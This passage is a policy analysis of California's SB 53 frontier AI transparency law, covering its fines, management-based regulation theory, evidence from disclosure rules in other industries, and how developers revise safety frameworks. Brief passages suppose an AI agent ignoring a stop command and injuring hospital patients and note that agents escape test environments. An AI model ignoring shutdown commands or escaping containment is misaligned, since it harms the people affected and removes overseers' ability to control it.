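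This last point is right about the statute, but a company's own framework may create the duty that the statute lacks. Suppose tests after release show that a model can guide a novice through making a virus. If the company promised in its framework to add filters to or withdraw any model with this capability, it breaks the law by leaving the model as it is. It probably has no duty under SB 53 to do anything if it promised only to run checks before release.

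The updating gap would matter most in a federal law, but California also widened the gap in its own law. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), late amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the act covers. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which legislators can ignore.

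ARI cited New York's RAISE Act as a model for closing the standards gap because the bill then required reasonable safeguards. New York dropped that requirement four months later. ARI thinks SB 53 does too little, but it doesn't share the objection's conclusion. It calls SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" and accepts that the act holds companies to their own commitments.

### Testing the premises

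The first premise is too narrow, because a law can also reduce harm by changing what someone else does. Suppose an AI agent ignores a command to stop, injures a patient in one hospital and is still running in ten others. The developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and the authority can tell the other hospitals to disconnect the agent. If they do, fewer patients get hurt, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

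The second premise is correct, and the legislature nearly admitted it. In one of the act's findings, in AGORA's copy, the legislature declares an intent to create more transparency but adds that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The act contains no general duty to take such care.

ARI's example of a company that promises essentially nothing goes slightly too far. The act requires a large developer to write and implement a framework, which it defines as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Attorney General could argue that a document without any protocols isn't a framework. But a company could get around that argument by including one easy test and one weak filter, so the gap is real.

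The third premise is also correct, but the law places some limits on weakening a framework. A company remains liable for breaches it committed under the old version. It must also publish a justification for the change, and the ban on misleading statements applies because the justification is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. If the company drops a test to meet a launch date but claims the test had become scientifically obsolete, the Attorney General could sue. A cautious company would give a reason that is true but uninformative, such as "simplifying our processes".

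The conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant all three premises. A law that sets no level of safety can't guarantee that it will reduce risk, but it may still do so if fines, lawsuits, customers or later legislators change how developers behave. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the effect of safety frameworks depends on how well companies carry them out. Outsiders have done only limited checks of how well companies do this, partly because most frameworks are new and no standard external audit existed when the report appeared.

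### What a $1 million fine can deter

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $38,000 a minute, so the largest fine for one violation of SB 53 equals about 26 minutes of its revenue.

| Maximum fine | Company with $500 million in revenue | Company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million per violation | 17.5 hours of revenue | 26 minutes |
| Earlier draft of SB 53: $10 million | 7.3 days | 4.4 hours |
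| EU's AI Act: 3% of worldwide turnover | 11 days, or slightly more because of the €15 million alternative | 11 days |

The amendments that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. For the smallest company with the full set of duties, the maximum fell from 10% of revenue to 0.2%. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

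Suppose the $20 billion company has promised a safety test that would delay its next model by two weeks, and the model will add 5% to its revenue, or $1 billion a year. The delay would cost about $38 million in revenue. A $1 million fine wouldn't change the company's decision about whether to run the test, even if it were certain to be caught. The Attorney General would have to prove about 38 violations to cancel the gain from skipping it. This might be possible for a long breach, because the act doesn't say how to count violations in one. If a court treated every day of a year-long breach as a new violation, the maximum fine would be $365 million, or 1.8% of the company's revenue.

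The fine should work better when compliance is inexpensive. A company gains little by publishing its framework late, so even a small fine and some embarrassment may be enough to prevent that. SB 53's penalty therefore enforces paperwork best and expensive safety promises worst, which is close to what the critics allege. For those promises, enforcement has to rely on the other consequences of a lawsuit, such as bad publicity and evidence that injured people can use in their own cases.

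### Why governments regulate planning

The academic case for laws like SB 53 predates modern AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguished three ways to regulate a company. In a meat plant, a technology-based rule might prescribe the equipment, a performance-based rule might limit the bacteria in the finished product, and a management-based rule would make the plant identify its own hazards, choose controls for them and keep records.

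Coglianese and Lazer compare these methods by what the government can easily find out. Limits on results work when officials can measure the results. Requiring specific equipment works when companies operate in similar ways and their technology is stable. Management-based regulation makes most sense when neither condition holds, because companies then know much more than the government about what would work.

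Frontier AI fits this description fairly well. Officials can't measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. The leading developers resemble one another at any one time, but their methods can change within months, so a rule that prescribed today's best filter might soon be useless.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply the theory to AI. They argue that a guardrail keeps a car on a known road, but AI is moving along too many new roads for officials to put guardrails on them all. They prefer a "leash", a flexible duty that keeps people at the company watching for new dangers. Much of their argument rests on the variety of AI uses, from driving to hiring. For SB 53, which covers a few developers and three routes to catastrophe, the pace of change is a better reason for flexibility than the variety of uses.

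The older laws of this kind differ from SB 53 in who can check the plan:

| Rule | What the company plans | Must it follow the plan? | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food safety rules for meat and poultry | Controls for hazards at each stage of processing | Yes | Federal inspectors, who can read the plan and all related records and take samples |
| US chemical accident rules | How to prevent and respond to accidents | Yes | Auditors every three years under the worker-safety rule; officials through surprise inspections under the environmental rule |
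| Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals | Ways to use fewer toxic chemicals | No | A state-authorised planner certifies the plan, which stays confidential |
| SB 53 | How to assess and reduce catastrophic risk | Yes | Anyone can read the published framework, but no official inspects the company |

According to Coglianese and Lazer, requiring a company to plan may be enough if the company will profit from carrying out its plan. Massachusetts relied on this idea, since a factory that studies its use of chemicals may find ways to save money. More often, they think, planning well and following through both cost the company more than it gains. The government then has to enforce both, so it needs the data behind the plan, the expertise to judge that data, and a way to see what the company does.

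Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that food inspectors typically lacked adequate expertise in microbial contamination, even though the department had inspectors in every plant it regulated. California's officials have no comparable routine access to AI companies. The theory therefore supports laws of SB 53's type better than it supports SB 53 itself. Coglianese and Crum also warn that good results are "never guaranteed" and suggest that a bad safety record could justify stronger measures, such as requiring a regulator to approve the company's plan.

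The theory also allows a government to combine planning rules with fixed limits. The Department of Agriculture added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning rules for meat. Coglianese and Crum would accept a similar mixture for AI, with fixed rules such as requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis service when someone asks how to harm themselves.

### Why binding promises can become vaguer

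SB 53 lets companies choose what to promise and then makes the promise binding. Coglianese and Lazer warned that under a similar arrangement, in which the government forces companies to carry out plans they made voluntarily, companies may plan less or hide what they find.

In their example, a firm is deciding whether to study its own operations. The study has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million to the firm, so its expected value is $100,000 before the cost of the study. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of revealing a safeguard that helps only the public, and the government would force the firm to spend $2 million on that safeguard. The expected value falls to minus $100,000 (10% of $1 million minus 10% of $2 million), so the firm doesn't do the study.

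SB 53 requires a large AI developer to set out its plans in a framework, but the developer chooses its own thresholds and tests. If it has promised an expensive safeguard for any model that fails a test, it has a reason to choose a test that its models will pass.

The same reasoning applies to the wording of a promise. Suppose a promise to have outside biologists test every model would earn a company $300,000 in goodwill, but keeping it has a 20% chance of delaying a launch at a cost of $5 million. Assume that outsiders always notice a breach and, for simplicity, that the company loses only the fine.

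| Fine for breaking the promise | What the company does if the test would delay the launch | Expected value of making the promise | Does it make the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Skips the test | $300,000 | Yes |
| $1 million | Skips the test and pays the fine | $100,000 | Yes |
| $10 million | Runs the test and accepts the delay | –$700,000 | No |

The small fine doesn't ensure that the company runs the test. Under the large fine, the company would avoid promising the test and write that it will "consider appropriate testing" instead. Raising SB 53's penalty may therefore make frameworks vaguer unless the law also sets a minimum standard for what companies must promise in them.

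Goodwill can be worth far more than $300,000, which would change the result. Companies that published precise promises before the law also can't weaken them without readers noticing. New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" also encourages precision, though a detailed description of a weak practice would satisfy it.

### Negligence suits and compliance for show

Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's fine, but the act preserves people's rights under other laws. Someone injured by an AI model could still sue its developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Published frameworks might help the lawsuit. If three developers have outside biologists test their models and a fourth doesn't, the victim can ask why the fourth didn't think it needed to. A company's own framework can also show that it knew about the danger.

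This could make some previously unprofitable safety measures profitable. In the earlier example, a $2 million test for a $10 million defect was a bad investment because customers had a one in ten chance of proving the developer responsible. If published documents raised that chance to one in four, the expected liability would rise from $1 million to $2.5 million, which is more than the test costs. How much the documents would help is unknown. They do little to prove that the model caused the injury, which may be the hardest part of the case.

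A framework might also help the company defend itself. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws. Virtually all companies now have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. Edelman argues that the laws were broad and ambiguous, so managers shaped what they meant in practice, often through largely symbolic policies. Judges then took having a policy as a sign of fair treatment without asking whether the policy worked.

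An AI company might similarly point to its framework, safety committee and yearly review as proof of reasonable care, and a jury might be impressed by 80 pages of procedure. SB 53 is vulnerable to this argument because it is vague about how much a framework must contain, and because nobody has a good measure of whether a framework prevents catastrophes.

Courts don't have to accept such a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that sailed into a storm without working radios, a federal appeals court held the owners responsible even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time. The court reasoned that an industry's usual practice could be too careless. A judge who followed that approach would ask whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, even if every competitor's framework was just as weak.

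Edelman's argument is also a problem for critics who want to replace SB 53 with a broad duty to avoid unreasonable risk. Civil rights law already prohibits discrimination itself, but employers responded with symbolic policies. Replacing a procedural duty with an outcome duty won't help much if the outcome is so vague that judges rely on the paperwork instead.

Audits have a related weakness. Power (1999) argues in *The Audit Society* that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver, and that audits can distort the organisations they examine. In an AI company, an auditor can easily confirm that someone signed a test report, but judging whether the test was hard enough takes far more skill. Managers may then prefer safeguards that leave a neat record to safeguards that work better. Power later developed this idea in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), which describes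 the audit trail as a process that both records what an organisation does and shapes it.

Power's criticism applies more to Illinois's law, which requires yearly audits, than to SB 53, which doesn't. It is a reason to give auditors enough expertise and access to question a test, but it doesn't justify having no audit, since a company that nobody checks can skip the test altogether.

### Whether customers and insurers will respond

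Disclosure can also work through the market. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) calls the intended process an "action cycle". The government makes a company publish information in a standard form. Customers see it, understand it and change what they buy, and the company notices and improves its product. The cycle fails if any step fails. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied 18 disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive.

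SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the act prescribes no common format or measure, so customers can't easily compare two developers. Weil and colleagues advise governments to look for tools other than disclosure when experts don't agree on how to measure a risk, when nobody can explain it clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks capacity. At least the first condition holds for catastrophic risk from AI. Researchers can help by translating developers' documents into something simpler. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that its scoring of frameworks can help companies that build on frontier models understand the legal and operational risks they take on, and help investors judge their exposure.

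Customers will probably press developers harder about some hazards than others. A bank has good reason to care whether its AI agent might break into another company's systems, because the bank could be sued. It has much less reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger make a virus. Most victims of an attack with that virus would never have bought anything from the developer, so they couldn't put pressure on it by withholding their business.

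An insurer that covers a developer's liability would have to pay for harm to strangers, so it has an incentive that the bank lacks. It could charge less to a developer with better safeguards, or refuse to cover one that won't show its test results. Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Environmental Protection Agency experimented with using insurers' engineers to check chemical plants. Insurers could check AI developers in a similar way, but this is still speculative. Policies also cap what the insurer pays. If the cap is $500 million, the insurer loses no more from a disaster that costs $100 billion than from one that costs $1 billion.

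Disclosure about some dangers can also draw attention away from others. Weil and colleagues note that hospitals required to report on some aspects of patient safety may let unreported ones get worse. An AI company might likewise move its best safety staff from work on fraud and companion chatbots to work on biological weapons, because its transparency report covers only the weapons. That would be a good decision if the weapons were the greater danger, but the company would be responding to the reporting rule whether or not they were.

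Legislators may be better able than customers to use the information, because they can write rules that protect people who never chose the product. But SB 53 accounts for only part of what legislators have learned so far. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face even though, in the state's view, the act didn't require a report. If the attack leads to a stronger law, that will support the case for disclosure in general more than the case for California's current reporting rules.

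### What the duties cost

Business groups make the opposite objection, that the law demands too much. *Full Disclosure* gives them some support. Its closing chapter, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, says that organisations spend millions of dollars on information that is "useless, out of date, or unintelligible". It adds that failed disclosure makes people trust institutions less, which may lead them to ignore an accurate warning later.

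If complying with SB 53 takes ten staff at $400,000 a year each, the annual cost of $4 million is 0.8% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.02% for one with $20 billion in revenue. The expense is trivial for the larger company, but the smaller one has a fair complaint, particularly since the cost is four times the maximum fine for a single violation.

The act also costs the state money. The California Legislature reproduces estimates that the Office of Emergency Services may need a few million dollars a year and the Department of Technology several hundred thousand. The Department of Justice would need at least a few hundred thousand dollars if it hired staff to enforce the act. These sums are small for overseeing some of the world's richest companies, which suggests that the burden on taxpayers is small and that enforcement may be limited.

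Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. This is a good reason to expect compliance to cost those companies little, but it also implies that the law changed little at them when it took effect. Its benefit there depends on which practices they would otherwise have dropped. SB 53 should change more, and cost more, at a developer that had published little.

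The business groups also objected that a company may not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The act largely addresses this, because the first report needs only a short description and the company can amend it later. Their request for 60 days to correct violations is harder to judge, because 60 days is reasonable for adding a missing web address but far too long for a company that has skipped a promised safety test and already released the model.

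### Disclosure that helps attackers

A transparency law could increase risk if criminals or hostile governments learned more from it than the public did. The business groups worried especially about the confidential summaries of risks from internal models. Each developer already holds this information about its own models, but Cal OES will hold summaries from every large developer, so a single theft there could expose them all.

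How serious this is depends on what the documents contain. The groups' letter quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which distinguishes general facts about a risk from specific weaknesses. Companies can publish general facts without undermining security, especially when others have already demonstrated the risk. They should be more careful with specific weaknesses, and warn those who can fix them before telling everyone else.

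For example, a company could safely publish that its model gives novices some help with making viruses and that it has therefore added filters. It shouldn't publish the wording that gets past the filters. Even the general statement helps thieves by telling them which model is worth stealing. But a determined attacker could probably find that out by trying several models, whereas a hospital or a legislator is unlikely to run those tests.

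SB 53 lets companies redact details for security reasons, which avoids most of the danger of disclosure but limits outside scrutiny. A biologist checking a virus test would need to see its questions, which may reveal the steps that novices find hardest, and the correct answers would explain how to perform those steps. That material isn't safe to publish, so only an official or an auditor with confidential access could check the test, and SB 53 doesn't give either of them that access.

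## Evidence from other industries on disclosure and reporting

Factories, mines, shops and restaurants have had duties to plan, disclose or report for decades, long enough for economists to check whether harm fell. Most of their studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes in places with and without a new rule. If injuries fall by 20% where the rule applies and by 12% in similar places where it doesn't, the estimated effect is a reduction of 8 percentage points. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, so critics usually attack that assumption.

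### Factories that had to write a plan

In the 1990s, fourteen American states made factories review their use of toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws did not prescribe equipment or a maximum level of pollution, which makes them the closest precedent for SB 53's framework duty. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 plants to compare factories in these states with those elsewhere. Plants with a planning duty reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their operations to produce less pollution in the first place. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals compared with similar plants.

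This is an imperfect counterexample to the claim that a law without a safety standard can't reduce harm. States chose whether to pass these laws, and a state that cared enough to pass one may also have inspected its factories more often. The factories also reported their own releases.

Planning can pay for itself when a factory finds ways to waste fewer chemicals, as Massachusetts had hoped. Some AI safeguards also benefit the developer. Better security, for example, protects its model weights, which may be its most valuable property. But a developer that delays a release because the model might help someone make a virus loses revenue and saves nothing. A planning duty would therefore probably do more to improve security than to make developers hold back risky models.

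Other planning schemes had mixed results. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those whose customers had made them adopt an environmental management system reported more improvement in energy use, recycling and spills than factories without one, but the two groups did not differ significantly in other areas. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 and could show that they polluted less than in 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme began. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the effects of such schemes range "from clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent". They warn that, without adequate incentives or a change of attitude, firms may follow the procedures without making a real effort.

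### Whether pollution fell or only the reported figures

Bennear's figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database and the best-known American experiment in disclosure. Since 1987, plants that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical have had to report how much of it they release. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective environmental tools.

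There are good reasons to doubt that disclosure caused all of this decline, or that all of it happened. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, points out that nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987, so nobody can compare the trend before and after the law. Bui linked oil refineries' reports to census data on what each plant produced and spent. The refineries became much cleaner, but their toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which the government already regulated. Much of the decline was therefore a by-product of conventional rules. Bennear (2008) got around the missing baseline by comparing chemicals that plants had to start reporting later with chemicals they already reported, and found little sign that the new duty made a difference, except for a small improvement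 in a couple of industries.

The reports may also be inaccurate. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared them with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the air. They also used Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of numbers, about 30% begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5% with the digit 9. The monitor readings showed this kind of pattern, but the plants' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants were not reporting those two chemicals accurately. Errors can also make the air look worse than it is. ProPublica reporters investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that the alarming data were wrong.

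Reporting thresholds can also make releases appear to fall more than they did. Suppose a plant must report its releases of a chemical only if it processes at least 25,000 pounds of it in a year. If the plant processes 25,500 pounds one year and 24,500 the next, its actual releases might fall by 4%, from 2,000 pounds to about 1,920, but its reported releases would fall to zero. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What do we really know?* that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts may have come from plants that stopped reporting because they were below a threshold. The same problem weakens the earlier evidence on planning laws, because a plant that uses slightly less of a chemical may drop out of the data.

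Toxic releases probably fell, but by less than the reports suggest, and disclosure was only part of the reason. Bui thinks disclosure most likely helped because state and local governments used the data to regulate more strictly. *Information Disclosure Policy* (Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, 2008) also found that the effect depended on what states did with the data. When a state only published the raw data for its own plants, the total weight of chemicals released fell but the risk to people's health hardly changed. Health risks fell significantly in states where officials analyzed the data. One possible reason is that a plant can reduce the total weight of its releases, and so appear to improve in the raw data, by giving up a heavy but fairly mild solvent while releasing just as much of a more toxic chemical.

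### Data breaches and the people who hear about them

Every American state now requires companies to tell people when a security breach has exposed their personal data. Legislators hoped that customers would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit, and that companies would improve their security to avoid embarrassment. The states passed these laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't have one yet.

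Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 to estimate that these laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. At most 35% of known identity thefts came from corporate breaches, so the laws would have prevented no more than about 2% of the total. Complaints are also an imperfect measure. In one survey cited in an earlier version of the paper, 56% of victims did not know how the thief had got their information.

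A later study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no later decrease in misuse of the data. The finding on the number of breaches is hard to interpret because, as Romanosky and colleagues had warned, many breaches enter the statistics only once a law forces companies to disclose them. If a law prevents 20 breaches and reveals 20 that companies would have hidden, the count stays the same. But increased disclosure doesn't easily explain why misuse did not fall, so the case for the basic laws is weak.

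The details of the law may explain some of the disagreement. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) separated the provisions that earlier researchers had treated as one. For each state, the study built a comparison from a weighted mix of other states with a similar history of identity theft. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* reproduces the main results:

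| Provision | Effect on reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to disclose a breach | Small |
| Right of victims to sue | Small |
| Duty to notify state regulators | Down about 10% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | Up 4% |

A rise of 4% from broader reporting is surprising. Perhaps people who get a letter about every trivial breach stop reading them. That would be a weak argument against a broad duty to report AI incidents, because those reports go to officials whose job is to read them, though officials can also receive too many.

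Notifying regulators may work better than notifying customers, because regulators can punish a company and customers often don't. In September 2014, the US home improvement retailer Home Depot acknowledged that criminals had stolen 56 million customers' card numbers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, examined 20 weeks of debit card sales at 302 of its stores. They reasoned that angry customers could easily switch to the rival chain Lowe's if it had a shop within three miles, so they compared the 188 stores that had one nearby with the 114 that didn't. Sales at the two groups changed by about the same amount.

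On its own, the study's estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a 15% fall. Its estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The study covers only one company and the first few months, but the breach was enormous and the customers were its victims. If they kept shopping there, people who use a chatbot for work seem unlikely to stop using it because it endangers strangers.

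### Old information in a new place

The mining industry provides better evidence that publicity can reduce harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, requires mine owners that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records. The records were already public, so the act changed only who was likely to see them.

Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared the mines of these companies with mines whose owners don't file such reports. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, the study covered 151 reporting owners, whose mines had about 11% fewer safety citations per inspection hour and 13% fewer injuries than the others. Productivity also fell, which suggests that some of the improvement came from working more slowly or carefully. Government inspectors issue the citations, so the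 citation result doesn't depend on a company's own account.

The main weakness is that companies with public investors tend to be larger and more visible than other mine owners, so any other pressure on large companies at the time could have produced the same pattern. Still, Christensen and colleagues favour greater awareness as the explanation, which is consistent with an experiment on restaurants. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes how the review site Yelp began to show hygiene scores from San Francisco's inspectors. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning.

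Frontier AI lacks the records that such a scheme would need. A mine's record consists of citations by inspectors who visit every mine and apply the same rules. No official inspects AI developers in California, so a summary in their financial reports would mostly repeat what they had written about themselves.

### Grades that misled the public and the researchers

Los Angeles County began grading restaurants for hygiene in January 1998, and restaurants displayed their grades where customers could see them. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that after grading began, hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The result became famous. *Full Disclosure*, the study of 18 disclosure policies, treated restaurant grades as a model for other policies, and nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades.

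Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the original result and showed why it was unreliable. The first study used data from 1995 to 1999. Using data from 1983 to 2009, they found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, and that illness fell across the region as the outbreak passed. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading rules, they found the same "effect".

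In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion but accepted that the decline in Los Angeles was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why admissions in Los Angeles began falling after their 1994 peak, years before the first grade appeared. The 20% figure is therefore no longer good evidence that disclosure prevents illness. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the original findings that inspection scores rose and that customers paid attention to the grades, so grading may have had effects that don't show up in hospital data.

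A grade can also change behaviour for the worse. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study of public report cards for heart surgery, which concluded that the report cards did more harm than good because they changed which patients received treatment. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. The surgeon can reduce it to 1% by turning away the 20 sickest patients, without operating any better, but some of the people who most need surgery may then not get it.

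An AI developer that picks easy tests for its models has even more freedom than the surgeon, who is judged on deaths, a measure everyone defines the same way.

### Confidential reports from pilots and hospital staff

American aviation separates learning from punishment. Pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to penalise them. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. Hospital staff have more reason to keep quiet, because they usually report to their employer, who may discipline them and may fear a lawsuit from the patient.

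This contrast suggests that protection is valuable but doesn't measure its effect, because flying differs from medicine in many other ways. The number of reports is also a poor guide to safety, since it can rise when people make more mistakes or when they become more honest about them. Aviation protects a person who made a mistake, whereas SB 53 places the duty to report on a company, which may have profited from the decision that led to the incident, so the same leniency would be harder to justify.

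### Four conditions, applied to frontier AI

Where the rules worked, people could measure the harm, the reports were comparable, at least some readers could act on them, and the people reporting had no strong reason to hide the truth. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

Mines have enough injuries each year for researchers to detect a 13% fall, but catastrophes are too rare to measure a law's effect this way. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year, and a law halves it. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 82% without the law and 90% with it, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence about whether the law had worked. Restaurant grading has a milder version of this problem. Ho and colleagues found that because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, methods that avoid false positives can't detect even fairly large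 effects.

Counting near misses could avoid this problem, because AI agents escape from test environments far more often than they cause deaths. A fall in escapes would be meaningful if developers monitored their agents equally well and counted escapes in the same way. However, California's definition of a critical safety incident excludes most of these escapes.

Toxic-release figures were hard to trust even though every factory measured chemicals in pounds. AI developers lack a common measure like this and write their own tests, so two companies that both report "low risk" may mean different things. A common test would help, but a badly chosen one could repeat the mistake of counting chemicals by weight regardless of how toxic they are. For example, it could reward a developer whose model refuses many harmless questions about biology but answers a few dangerous ones.

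Of these conditions, an audience able to act is the easiest for legislators to influence. In several of the studies, disclosure seems to have worked through governments, when regulators were notified of breaches or when governments analyzed chemical data. California's emergency office can't order changes to a model, and readers will learn much less from its anonymous yearly summary than from the analysis that reduced health risks from chemicals. New York's new office can ask for more information, which makes it more like the regulators in those studies.

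SB 53 protects some employees who make reports, but it doesn't protect a company that reports a near miss. The company has more reason to report honestly if officials could find out about the incident anyway. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* makes a similar point about factories, whose reported releases may vary with the regulator's ability to verify them.

Some findings from other industries are therefore much more useful for AI policy than others:

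| Finding elsewhere | Does it apply to frontier AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning duties reduced pollution | In part | Factories could save money by wasting less, but many AI safeguards only cost money |
| Telling regulators about breaches worked better than telling customers | Probably | Most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers |
| Recorded breaches rise when disclosure becomes compulsory | Yes | A new duty reveals events that companies used to keep to themselves |
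| Organisations can improve their figures without improving safety | Yes | Developers choose their own tests and thresholds |
| Laws reduced harm by about 6% to 13% | No | These figures come from common harms, and there is no reason to expect the same percentage for rare ones |

Given the third finding, a large number of incidents in California's first annual summary might mean that companies are complying with the law, and a small number might mean that they aren't.

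Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, would object to demanding much stronger proof before passing such laws. They warn that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Like the California report, they want early AI rules to help people identify and study the risks. The history of toxic chemicals gives this argument some support, because the inventory produced the first national record of releases, which states could then use to regulate. This history also suggests a fairer test for SB 53 than the number of catastrophes, which is whether, within a few years, its reports have told officials something they didn't know and led to better rules.

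## What developers have disclosed and whether they follow their own rules

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and much of what it requires companies to tell the state is confidential. The public record consists mainly of what companies have published, outsiders' attempts to check it, and a few disputes.

### What the frameworks promise

In February 2026, a year after the deadline set at Seoul, Bengio and colleagues still listed only twelve developers with safety frameworks. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai had signed the original commitments but were not on the list. The list did include NVIDIA and Magic, which were not original signers.

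A company can publish a framework that promises little. The research group SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is demanding, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so missing science doesn't fully explain the low scores.

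There seems to be no published grading against SB 53's ten subjects. SaferAI's criteria don't follow those subjects or the Seoul text, but some of them come close:

| Seoul promise or SB 53 subject | What SaferAI graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Whether outsiders could verify the company's risk limit | All twelve below 25% |
| Apply safeguards | Planned measures against loss of control | Median 6% |
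| Involve outsiders | External audit and review | G42 90%, Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% |
| Make named people responsible | A dedicated executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%, median 0% |

Nine of the twelve also scored zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet.

These grades measure what a company promises in its framework, not what it does. At least six of the twelve companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their frameworks, so some grades apply to promises that are no longer in force.

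### Transparency scores before the law took effect

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition used new indicators and added secretive companies, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies that did not submit reports. But established companies' scores fell too: Mistral's by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2. Some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but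 not in 2025.

The scores predate SB 53, and the law might not raise them much. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use, and SB 53 requires little of this in its transparency reports. Most companies already disclosed some results of risk tests, which the law does require, but they often described their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

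### Promises that changed without notice

A developer can avoid breaking a commitment by revising it first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by seven developers. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision would learn of each material change.

Zhu's strict standard counts a change as silent unless the company's account makes clear what changed and in which direction. The lenient standard counts it as silent only if the account doesn't mention it at all. For example, if a company lengthens its testing interval from three months to six and its changelog says only that testing procedures have changed, the change is silent under the strict standard but not the lenient one. Across eight revisions with 392 material changes, 64% were silent by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one. xAI made the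 other four revisions and published no account of them.

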